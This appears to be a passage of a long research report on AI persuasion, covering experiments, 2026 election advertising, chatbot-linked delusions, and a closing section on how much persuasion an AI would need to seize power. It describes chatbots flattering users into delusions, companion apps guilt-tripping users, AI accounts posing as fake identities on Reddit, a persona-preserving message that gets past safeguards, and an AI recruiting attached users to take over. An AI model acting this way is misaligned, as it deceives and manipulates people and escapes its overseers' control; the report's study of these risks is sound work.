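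*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) identifies two obstacles to this kind of training. Simulated listeners have to react realistically, and the outcome of a conversation does not show which remarks made the difference. The paper's method helps with the second obstacle by measuring the simulated listener's beliefs after every turn, which gives the persuader feedback on each remark. But that feedback is only as good as the simulation. Li and Ji found that simulated people often respond to persuasion differently from real ones, which suggests that an AI trained this way could become excellent at persuading other AIs but only slightly better at persuading people.

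### Newer models

Chen and colleagues tested seven models from four companies in August and November 2025, on the American minimum wage and on college fees for illegal immigrants. They measured how much a conversation raised the share of people who supported the AI's side. In the November experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised it by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. These figures can't be compared with effects on a 0–100 rating, because a small change of opinion can turn an opponent into a supporter.

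Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. Since Grok 4 took part in both experiments, it can serve as a rough yardstick for the others:

| Company | Lead over Grok 4 in August | Lead over Grok 4 in November |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4 points (Claude Sonnet 4) | 6.9 points (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| OpenAI | −0.4 points (GPT-4.1) | 3.8 points (GPT-5) |
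| Google | 1.8 points (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 2.9 points (Gemini 3) |

All three companies' newer models were further ahead of Grok 4 than their older ones, which fits the conclusion. But each lead is uncertain by about three points either way, and the AI always argued against the participant's existing view in November, which it had not done in August. Grok 4 was also the least persuasive model in November, even though at its release it scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Persuasiveness evidently depends on more than what such tests measure.

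The instruction to rely on information also worked less reliably than before. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0, and on average it made no difference. Citing sources and numbers had no clear link with changes of opinion. Suggesting an action, such as signing a petition, had the strongest link, but models may make such suggestions mainly to people who already seem convinced, so the suggestions may not have caused the changes.

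A comparison over a longer period also suggests that persuasiveness has grown slowly. In experiments up to May 2025, models told to rely on information moved British participants by 10.6 points. In the contest with experts, which ended a year later, newer models using the same strategy moved similar participants by about 13 points, although the conversations were longer and the debaters had chosen issues they expected to argue well. Mathematical ability grew much faster over roughly the same period. Chen and colleagues note that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, rose from 1% in June 2024 to 41% in December 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on the test's hardest tier.

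### Why persuasion might come first

When Altman made his forecast in 2023, there were good reasons to expect persuasion to come early. Language models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it written to persuade. Companies then train them partly on people's judgements of which answers are better, which favors answers that please an audience.

A persuader can also make mistakes and still succeed. Listeners usually don't notice a false statistic about housing, whereas one false step ruins a mathematical proof. In the contest with experts, the AI won largely by quickly producing many plausible claims, which takes less reasoning ability than original research.

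### Why persuasion might come later

Models are easier to train in mathematics than in persuasion, because a computer can check a proof at almost no cost, while persuasion has to be tested on people, whose responses vary a great deal. Suppose that opinion changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, and a company wants to know whether one style of reply beats another by a single point. It would need about 6,300 people for each style to detect that difference reliably. At 20 minutes per person and £12 an hour, the rate in the contest with experts, this one comparison would cost about £50,000.

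Chats with a company's own users would be free, but they rarely show whether anyone changed their mind. Training for lasting effects would be even slower, because the company would have to wait months for each result.

A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* gives an evolutionary reason to expect AI to surpass humans at mathematics and programming before persuasion. People who could persuade others have probably had more children for a very long time, so evolution has had time to improve people's ability to persuade. There has been no comparable selection for skill at proving theorems. By Mercier's account, evolution also made listeners vigilant, which makes persuasion harder for humans and machines alike.

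Language is a counterexample. Evolution shaped people to speak fluently too, yet AI could write fluently years before it could do original mathematics. Evolution also prepared people to persuade aloud, face to face, among people they knew, not to type 300-word replies full of statistics, which is how the AI beat the debaters. When researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the debaters, as one might expect from the evolutionary argument. The commenter was also unsure of the argument, because language models already seemed good at written debate. Another commenter replied that reasoned debate takes different skills from raw persuasion.

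### Which came first?

In the studies that Hölbling and colleagues had found by May 2025, AI and humans were still about equally persuasive. The contest with experts began that October, and many of its conversations with elite debaters took place around November. By about the end of 2025, therefore, AI was more persuasive than some of the most skilled human debaters in text conversations about policy.

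The most famous mathematical results came later. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The proof has 17 million lines of computer code, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that proof-checking programs accepted every step.

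On these dates, persuasion came first by most of a year. But beating champion debaters is a lesser feat than proving the Riemann hypothesis, because other people had beaten those debaters before, while nobody had proved the hypothesis in more than 160 years. A comparable feat of persuasion would be one that no human has achieved, and AI has not done anything like that.

Solving famous problems is also not the same as general intelligence. According to the newsletter Latent Space, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that artificial general intelligence had arrived. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, more modestly described it as the automated research intern he had wanted. An intern does not outperform the best professionals, so by that description AI did not yet have superhuman general intelligence.

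Persuasion looks different on a broad definition too. Beyond text chats with strangers, AI has not clearly beaten the best salespeople, negotiators or politicians, and Linch's overall estimate places it below an ordinary professional. The answer therefore depends on how broadly one defines each ability:

| Superhuman persuasion means beating the best people at... | Compared with solving famous mathematical problems | Compared with beating professionals at most mental work |
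|---|---|---|
| Text conversations about policy | Persuasion came first, by most of a year | Persuasion came first |
| The same conversations, at human length and speed | Mathematics came first | Neither has clearly happened |
| Most kinds of persuasion | Mathematics came first | Neither has clearly happened |

The middle row should arguably be left out. Nobody discounts the proof of the Riemann hypothesis because no person could write its 17 million lines, so it would be odd to discount persuasion because no person could type that fast.

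Part of Altman's forecast is also true by definition. If general intelligence covers nearly every mental task, it includes persuasion, so an AI could hardly be superhuman at general intelligence and still persuade less well than people do. The rest of the forecast is that superhuman persuasion would come "well before" superhuman general intelligence, but Altman did not say how long before. If AI surpassed professionals at most mental work in 2027, its lead in text persuasion would have come only a year or two earlier. If AI did not surpass them until 2040, the forecast would look very good for text conversations but could still fail for persuasion as a whole.

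By October 2025, Altman was more worried about accidental persuasion by AI than about an intentional takeover, according to the summary of Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). Accidental influence may depend more on how many people talk with AI, and how often, than on how skilfully AI argues, so this influence could become enormous even if no AI ever beats a champion debater.

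## Why has so little AI persuasion been seen outside experiments?

By about the end of 2025, AI could out-argue elite debaters in text chats, and any campaign or government could rent or download a capable model. Yet there is little sign that AI has changed many votes or opinions outside experiments. This may be because the experiments exaggerate how persuasive AI is, because most people never start a conversation with a persuasive AI, or because successful persuasion goes unnoticed.

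### Experiments during real elections

In *Nature* in 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues published the experiments closest to real politics. They ran them during the campaigns for the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. As Simon explains, they randomly assigned participants to talk with an AI that supported one of the leading candidates.

About two months before the American election, an AI that argued for Kamala Harris moved Donald Trump's supporters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. An AI that argued for Trump moved Harris's supporters less. In Canada and Poland, AI moved opposing voters by about 10 points. The conversations changed preferences more than traditional video advertisements usually do. The AI persuaded people mainly with facts and evidence, but some of its claims were false, and in all three countries the models that argued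 for right-wing candidates made more of these false claims.

The smaller American effect fits Kalla and Broockman's idea that voters are hard to move once they have heard the arguments, since few Americans had anything left to learn about Trump. A change of a few points also rarely changes a vote. Someone whose support for Harris rises from 10 to 14 out of 100 will still vote for Trump. Because the participants had agreed to join a study, the results do not show how many voters would talk with a campaign's AI if it contacted them.

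### What campaigns bought in 2026

Tadepalli argues that the persuasive power measured in studies has not carried over to the real world. His main evidence is the American midterm elections of November 2026, in which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements.

Tadepalli takes this figure from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising. The group counts ads that campaigns generated or enhanced with AI, and its totals are minimums. Its *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) identified 164 such ads by early September, and its *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) put the spending at $137 million by mid-October. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that the final sum was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure and that 90% of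 the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

The sum is small for an American election. Total ad spending had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so AI-generated ads accounted for less than 3% of the total.

These advertisements also made little use of the ability the experiments measured. According to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026), AI let Republicans show their opponents beside polarizing Democrats such as Hillary Clinton. Campaigns used AI to make pictures rather than to answer voters' objections. Simon notes that in the large British experiments, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than single messages, depending on the model.

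Tadepalli writes that the campaigns acknowledged that the advertisements were not very effective. Republican strategists sound less certain in Javaid (2026), *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. They say that campaigns are still learning how to use AI in advertisements and have many things left to try. James Talarico, one of the candidates who appeared most often in deepfakes (realistic fake videos or recordings), won his Senate race in Texas, but one victory does not show whether the deepfakes lost him votes.

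### What the election results can show

Tadepalli also argues that if AI advertising had changed many minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, since they bought most of it. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, a figure he takes from the Washington Post.

This is good evidence that AI advertising did not produce a landslide, but it cannot rule out a modest effect. Suppose that Republicans paid for half of all advertising, so that AI-generated advertisements made up about 5% of theirs. If all their advertising gained them two points, and AI made that 5% twice as effective, the extra gain would be 0.1 points, which is too small to detect when the polling error is four points.

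Polls can be wrong because some groups are less willing to answer them, pollsters misjudge who will vote, or people decide late. Polls also reflect the effect of any advertisements people had already seen. Campaigns had spent at least $80 million by early September, so much of the effect, if there was one, would already have been in the October polls.

The advertisements may also have provoked a backlash. The Washington Post, quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP's AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026), reported that Democrats shunned AI-generated advertisements and presented them as proof that Republicans did not care about the truth. But many viewers may not have known that the advertisements were AI-generated. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that over 70% of AI campaign videos did not disclose the use of AI. Polls taken afterwards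 cannot measure the advertisements' effect, but a campaign could measure it by showing them only in some randomly chosen areas and comparing the results with other areas.

### Getting voters to reply

A few campaigns did use AI to text with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* explains that campaigns load a language model with approved material and tell it how to engage voters. The model can then hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds. Ace Parsi, who described himself as "personally pretty against AI", used the technology while running for Congress as a Democrat in West Virginia.

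According to Tadepalli, one campaign told CBS that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot, but 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. Out of 100,000 voters, that would be 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long exchanges. An hour of texting may include long gaps, but few voters give a campaign that much attention in any form. The chatbot seems to have held the interest of some people once they replied.

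The Chinese website 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) gives an even lower figure in *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026). It summarises a news feature in *Science* and reports that only 73 of 8,000 people (0.9%) were willing to talk about politics with an AI.

Voters also ignore texts from human volunteers, so a low reply rate does not show that AI is worse than people at texting voters. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* reports that campaign texts have become so common that many voters ignore them. A seller of AI texting told the magazine that some people reply more readily when they know they are texting with an AI, but he had only anecdotes to support this and a financial interest in the claim. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), others in the industry say that political texts are a limited and annoying tool that AI will not improve.

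Voters may also reply later. The co-founder of Convos, which makes chatbots for candidates, told Deseret News (2026) that voters can answer its texts at any time during the campaign. A voter who ignores a text in July might use the same number in October to ask about taxes.

### Influence operations without an audience

Tadepalli's other evidence comes from covert influence operations, in which governments or companies pose as ordinary people online. OpenAI has published reports since 2024 on operations that used ChatGPT. The first report covered five, and none scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. At 1, posts stay on one platform and only the operation's own accounts spread them. At 6, an operation provokes violence or a government response. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

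OpenAI published that first report in May 2024, so it provides little evidence about the much better models of late 2026. But better writing might not have helped these operations, because they failed to reach much of an audience. A new account with no followers has almost no readers, however good its arguments are.

Tadepalli also mentions hundreds of fake accounts, found by a watchdog called the Midas Project, that argued for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China. He doubts they changed anyone's mind, which is a reasonable guess, but he gives no measurement of their effect.

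### Attention, trust and existing views

Simon thinks being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that shifting a view the person already holds is harder still. Trust is another obstacle. Tadepalli points out that participants in experiments trust the AI as a source by default, whereas a canvasser on a doorstep has to talk fast before the door closes.

These obstacles multiply. The share of people who end up persuaded is roughly the share the AI reaches, times the share of them who engage, times the share of them who are then persuaded, times the share of them who stay persuaded until it matters. In an experiment that measures persuasion right after the chat, every factor except the third is close to 100%.

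Suppose a campaign has the phone numbers of a million voters who do not support its candidate. In the table, the 1.7% reply rate is a real figure. The share who stay persuaded for months, 15%, is close to the 14% of AI's effect that remained at the follow-up to the contest with experts. The other numbers are illustrative.

| Situation | Reached | Engage | Persuaded | Stay persuaded | Votes gained |
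|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent months before the election | 80% | 1.7% | 10% | 15% | 204 |
| The same, with an AI twice as persuasive | 80% | 1.7% | 20% | 15% | 408 |
| The original AI, in the last week | 80% | 1.7% | 10% | 80% | 1,088 |
| Texts sent months before, with ten times as many replies | 80% | 17% | 10% | 15% | 2,040 |
| Voters ask a chatbot they already use, in the last week | 30% | 20% | 10% | 80% | 4,800 |

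If all one million people had talked with the AI in an experiment, 100,000 of them would have been persuaded right after the conversation. The first campaign gains 204 votes with the same AI. So the experiments and the disappointing field results can both be right.

Making the AI twice as persuasive helps this campaign less than sending the texts later or getting more replies. The bottom row has the largest gain because voters start the conversation themselves. But that gain would require a chatbot that takes sides, and only its developer or someone who tampered with it could arrange that.

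In practice, the factors also depend on each other. Kalla and Broockman's results suggest that waiting until the last week might lower the share of people persuaded. People who reply to a campaign's texts may already like the candidate, which would leave few votes to win among them.

### The price of a persuaded voter

According to Simon, the political scientist Zhongren Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter would cost between $48 and $75 with a language model, compared with $100 by traditional campaign methods. These figures include the cost of reaching people. With $10 million, a campaign could therefore persuade 100,000 voters by traditional methods, or between about 133,000 and 208,000 with AI.

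Generating AI arguments costs almost nothing, so most of the $48 to $75 must go toward getting voters to listen. That expense limits a campaign's savings from using AI to between a quarter and a half of the total cost. The estimate comes from survey experiments and a simulation, not from counted votes. Chen and colleagues also noted that traditional methods are much easier to scale up, since a campaign can buy more television time but may run out of voters willing to chat with an AI.

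### A covert test on Reddit

The strongest evidence that AI can persuade people outside the laboratory comes from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum. Users post an opinion for others to argue against and publicly credit any comment that changes their mind. From late 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments there for about four months.

According to Linch, the AI accounts were better at changing minds than about 98% of human users. The researchers' unpublished draft reported that the AI accounts' comments earned credit three to six times as often as those of ordinary users.

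In different comments, the AI also posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor who specialised in abuse, and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. Users were furious, and the researchers decided not to publish, so other scientists never got a full paper to check.

The success is impressive but hard to interpret. Readers may have responded to the invented life stories rather than the arguments, and the experiment did not separate the two. Many human comments on the forum are quick remarks rather than serious attempts to persuade, so the average user is easy to beat. Readers also risk nothing by crediting a comment, and nobody checked whether their new opinions lasted.

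Most importantly, the forum lacks the obstacles that made the campaigns fail. People who post there ask for opposing arguments, read the replies, and are willing to change their minds. The result therefore fits Simon's account that AI persuades well once it has a willing listener.

Linch thinks the dishonesty makes the test more realistic, because anyone using AI for fraud or to seize power would lie too. In OpenAI's test, people rated arguments GPT-4o wrote in the style of the forum, and the model scored only around the 78th percentile. The live accounts did far better, which suggests that tests under ethical limits may understate what a dishonest AI could do. However, the two tests measured different things, since raters can admire an argument without changing their minds.

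### Hidden successes and restrained models

Believers also reply to Tadepalli that successful covert persuasion would be hard to see. The Reddit experiment supports them. No user of the forum complained that the accounts might be AI, and the public learned of the test only because the researchers told the moderators. OpenAI's reports likewise cover only the operations it caught, and it cannot watch people who run a downloaded model on their own computers.

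Secrecy could plausibly hide a few successful operations, but not a large number unless the chance of exposing each one is much lower than 10%. At 10%, investigators would miss all of ten operations 35% of the time, but all of 50 only 0.5% of the time. Secrecy also hides who did the persuading better than it hides the results. If AI had moved millions of votes, the swing would have needed an explanation, even if nobody knew its cause.

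Developers' rules may also keep AI persuasion rare. OpenAI has prohibited political campaigning with its models. Some models also refuse certain requests, as GPT-5.2 did when experimenters asked it to promote conspiracy theories. A campaign that obeys such rules may have to use a weaker or more cautious model.

But rules cannot be the whole explanation, because anyone can get around them by downloading a model and training it to persuade. Operators willing to break rules have been able to do this for some time, and their main obstacle is the lack of an audience.

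### An ordinary professional, or less

Linch, writing for Forethought in October 2026, estimated that AI's persuasive ability was between that of the median person and the median professional. Linch's scale has two levels above the median professional. The first is the best humans, such as Bill Clinton talking politics in person or Henry Kissinger at diplomacy, and the second is an AI clearly better than them in several important ways.

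Linch holds this view with moderate uncertainty, and suspects that experiments do not bring out everything the newest models can do.

Linch gives more weight to AI's small effects in the world than to experiments, which treats a lack of influence as a lack of ability. Even a superb salesperson will sell nothing if nobody answers their calls. Linch's definition of persuasion, however, includes attracting attention. On that definition, the campaign's 1.7% reply rate counts against AI's persuasiveness, but only if human texters get more replies. On a narrower definition, which covers only what happens once someone is listening, the reply rate doesn't measure how persuasive AI is.

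## Who is most easily influenced by AI, and do long relationships matter?

Campaigns struggle to get people to reply to their chatbots, but hundreds of millions of people start conversations with ChatGPT every week, and some talk with it for hours a day. A few of these users may change enormously, and influence may build up over months. Experiments that average over single conversations with paid volunteers could miss both effects.

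### Delusions in long conversations

Since 2025, doctors and journalists have described people who became delusional during long conversations with chatbots. A delusion is a belief that does not change in the face of conflicting evidence. The press calls this "AI psychosis", but that is not a recognised diagnosis. People can also have delusions without the hallucinations and disorganised thinking that psychosis often involves.

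Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 users who, according to the users or their families, had suffered psychological harm. About half of the logs contained pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light. The chatbots attached grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. One told a user that an idea was the kind that becomes intellectual property worth billions. The chatbots also implied that they had feelings or consciousness in 21.2% of their messages. These percentages are approximate, because a language model labelled the messages and agreed with human raters about 78% of the time.

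The logs show what such conversations are like but not how common they are, since the researchers looked for people who had been harmed. Hospital records give a rough idea. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at a medical centre in Tennessee. They found 28 whose chatbot use had worsened their psychosis, or about one in 7,700. A similar search of nearly 54,000 Danish patients' records, described in Aarhus University's *New research*, found 38 who seemed to have been harmed by chatbot use, or about one in 1,400, but this count also includes harms such as suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. Both searches probably missed cases, because doctors can only record chatbot use they know about.

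OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer calculated that 0.07% of 800 million weekly users would be 560,000 people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gives no new percentages but reports more than 900 million weekly users. If the 2025 percentages still held, about 630,000 people would show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week, and about 1.35 million would show signs of heightened attachment.

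These numbers do not show how many people ChatGPT has harmed. About one person in 300 has schizophrenia, so 900 million users would include about three million people with the illness even if chatbots affected nobody.

OpenAI also warns that its methods produce false alarms. Suppose 0.02% of users had these symptoms, and a detector caught 90% of them but wrongly flagged 0.05% of everyone else. It would flag about 0.07% of all users, and nearly three-quarters of those would be false alarms. The detector could also miss people who hide their symptoms or describe them in unusual ways.

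### Does the chatbot cause the delusions?

A chatbot might cause delusions in people who would otherwise have stayed well, or worsen delusions that people already have. Or it might only attract people who are already ill. Each explanation seems to fit some cases, but few cases fit only one.

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) presents the best case for causation. The patient was a medical professional who understood how language models work and had no history of psychosis or mania. After 36 hours without sleep, she began using GPT-4o and tried to find out whether her dead brother had left an AI version of himself. She then spent another sleepless night with the chatbot. But severe sleep loss can itself trigger mania or psychosis, so the chatbot may not have been the main cause.

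*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man whose illness began with drug use. The chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice, which suggests it made an existing illness worse.

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old whose illness came before his heavy chatbot use. He already believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission, and he started spending most evenings alone with an AI chatbot only after his diagnosis. New technology has long provided material for delusions. A psychiatric paper from 1919 described patients who believed that a machine was influencing them, in one case through invisible wires.

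Bergson and colleagues classified their 28 cases similarly. They judged that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 18 patients and triggered new ones in three previously healthy people. In six others, AI had become the subject of the delusion. Seventeen of the 28 patients were having their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 patients who had used chatbots harmlessly. People may therefore be especially vulnerable when a psychotic illness is beginning. But symptoms often start long before a patient sees a doctor, so a first recorded episode does not show that the chatbot started the illness.

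Reports of this kind cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis, according to the review *The Parallel Consultation*. Researchers would need to know whether the delusions or the heavy chatbot use came first. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a planned study that will compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records. If chatbots cause many new cases, rather than only attracting people who are already ill, first episodes should become more common in the population as chatbot use spreads.

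### Flattery without a plan

The suspected mechanism is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users and flatter them. It arises partly because training on people's ratings favours answers that please them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term user feedback.

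Sycophancy can change someone's beliefs without anyone intending it. Suppose a user gives a new theory of physics a 1% chance of being right and assumes that the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a true theory as with a false one. After ten separate agreements, the user's odds rise from 1:99 to 1,024:99, a probability of about 91%. But if the chatbot would have agreed with any theory, its agreement is no evidence, and the user should still give the theory a 1% chance.

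The user chose the theory in this example, and the chatbot only made it seem more credible. Something similar happened with romance in the logs that Moore and colleagues studied. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within the next three messages. Conversations also continued more than twice as long after romantic messages as after others. The romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to become romantic.

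After OpenAI withdrew the April update, Moore and colleagues still found sycophancy and delusions in conversations with GPT-5. OpenAI reports that clinicians judged an improved version of GPT-5 to give 39% fewer undesirable responses than GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations. But in a test published in March 2026, every version of ChatGPT still responded badly to psychotic prompts too often for clinical use, according to Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT unwittingly reinforces users’ psychotic ideations*.

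Eight American states argue that the flattery is a deliberate part of the product. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that their attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that it designed ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect, that it already has industry-leading protections for young users, and that it will keep adding safeguards. The states still have to prove their allegations. In February, when OpenAI already faced private lawsuits over mental health, it had asked the public to reserve judgement because initial court filings often leave out important facts.

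### Trials lasting several weeks

Randomised trials can show whether repeated conversations change ordinary users. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI ran one of the first large trials, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

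People who used ChatGPT more each day ended the trial lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people, even after the researchers accounted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so ChatGPT may have made heavy users lonelier, or people who were already becoming lonelier may have used it more. On average, both loneliness and time with other people fell slightly during the trial. Because every participant used a chatbot, the trial can't rule out other causes of these changes, such as holidays.

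In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking with Replika, a popular AI companion, or playing word games without a chatbot. Replika had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

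*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that repeated conversations affect ordinary people. The researchers changed a language model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The most relationship-seeking version joked, talked about its supposed feelings and expressed interest in becoming closer, while the least was cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions and had them talk with it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

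| Outcome | Effect of relationship-seeking AI compared with relationship-avoiding AI |
|---|---|
| How engaging it was in the first conversation | +11 points |
| How engaging it was in the twentieth conversation | +4 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Belief that AI really is conscious | +4.9 points |
| Emotional health | No detectable effect |
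| Loneliness and social connection | No detectable effect |

People in the trial grew more attached to the relationship-seeking AI even as they found it less engaging. Moderate friendliness produced the most attachment, and the friendliest version put some people off. Letting the AI remember earlier conversations mostly made no difference, which is some evidence against the idea that an AI gains power over people by getting to know them. However, the AI was not trying to persuade anyone with what it remembered.

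The change in beliefs about consciousness is an example of influence without intent, because the researchers did not tell the AI to argue that it was conscious. Kirk and colleagues tested another 1,506 people who had a single conversation, and found no such change a month later. They conclude that the change requires repeated contact. But the group with repeated contact had been talking with the AI until the end of the study, so an effect that appeared after one conversation and faded within a month could have produced the same difference.

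None of these trials can reveal much about rare, severe harm. If a month of daily conversations caused delusions in one person in 10,000, a trial of 2,000 people would have about an 82% chance of including no cases. The heaviest user in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged less than 28 minutes a day, whereas some of the people Moore and colleagues studied exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months.

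### Does persuasion add up?

The long trials measured loneliness and attachment, not whether an AI could gradually persuade people. *Talk2AI* (2026) points out that most persuasion experiments measure opinions only once after the conversation, and it provides a collection of repeated persuasive conversations to help fill this gap.

How much persuasion can build up depends partly on how quickly each effect fades. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that 36% to 42% of the effect of one conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If each conversation moves someone 10 points and 40% of that remains a month later, the total effect of monthly conversations is 10 + 4 + 1.6 and so on, which levels off at about 17 points. With weekly conversations, it levels off at about 52 points.

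With one conversation a day, the same calculation gives more than 300 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. Later conversations must therefore eventually add less than earlier ones, perhaps because the AI runs out of new arguments. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* found resistance to repeated arguments, so the gains may shrink quickly. But a trusted companion might persuade differently from a stranger who argues about policy, which these trials did not test.

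### From vulnerable users to everyone

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* treats AI psychosis as clear evidence that existing AI can hack people. Some users have wrecked their lives for no gain except the delusion of being historically important or intellectually special. The essay concedes that these users are probably more mentally ill than average, but predicts that smarter models will affect more people who are not.

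Whether that follows depends on how vulnerability is distributed. Suppose that it follows a bell curve and that today's chatbots can draw only the most vulnerable 0.07% of people into a delusion. This borrows OpenAI's percentage purely as an illustration. A more influential AI would then affect many more people:

| Increase in the AI's influence, in standard deviations of vulnerability | Share of people affected |
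|---|---|
| None | 0.07% |
| 1 | 1.4% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 3.2 | 50% |

If delusions instead require something that most people lack, such as a developing psychotic illness, a better AI might affect nearly all of that small group and hardly anyone else. The evidence does not settle which explanation is right. Mild delusional experiences occur in the general population, which fits the bell curve. Scores on suggestibility scales also roughly follow a bell curve, but it is only an assumption that vulnerability to delusions does. The increase in influence is also hypothetical, and companies are training newer models to challenge delusions.

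Skeptics also object that harming someone is much easier than steering them, just as crashing a program is easier than controlling it. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, one user tried to found a church, others believed they had supernatural powers, and others thought somebody was watching them. Nobody had chosen these outcomes, and an AI trying to get a particular engineer to hand over a password would gain nothing by giving that engineer an unrelated delusion.

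The delusions did follow some pattern. All 19 users came to treat their chatbot as sentient, and some developed rituals to preserve its personality across sessions. One user asked the chatbot for a message that would maintain its personality despite safeguards, then pasted the reply into several conversations. Believers can cite this as behaviour that served the AI persona, although the user had asked for the message.

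Companion apps provide better evidence of steering users towards a chosen goal. An audit described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* found that five of six major apps used emotional manipulation when users said goodbye, such as making them feel guilty for leaving. These tactics significantly increased engagement among people from the general population. Getting someone to chat for longer is a small success, but it served the companies' interests and did not depend on users being mentally ill.

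If an AI needs only a few willing helpers, it may not matter whether most people can be manipulated. The AI could look for people already attached to it and ask them for help.

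## How much persuasion would an AI need to gain power?

An AI would not need to persuade most people to gain power, or to persuade anyone of something absurd. Much of the dispute about superhuman persuasion is therefore about how much persuasive power would be enough, rather than how much is possible. If a little would be enough, skeptics could be right that most people are hard to persuade and still be wrong about the danger.

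### A few people in the right places

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that the threshold for gaining power is low because humans such as Lenin and Napoleon have taken over states. Critics can answer that such leaders never had full control, since other people limited what they could do. The essay replies that twentieth-century dictators could still order their countries to build whatever weapons and factories they needed, and that this would be enough power for an AI that planned to do without humans later.

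Critics also attribute these successes to luck, since Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his opportunity. The essay answers that an AI could fail for years too, and that AI may itself cause the kind of upheaval that creates such opportunities. But this assumes that an AI could try again after failing. A failed revolutionary can go into exile and come back, whereas people may switch off or retrain an AI after its first failed attempt.

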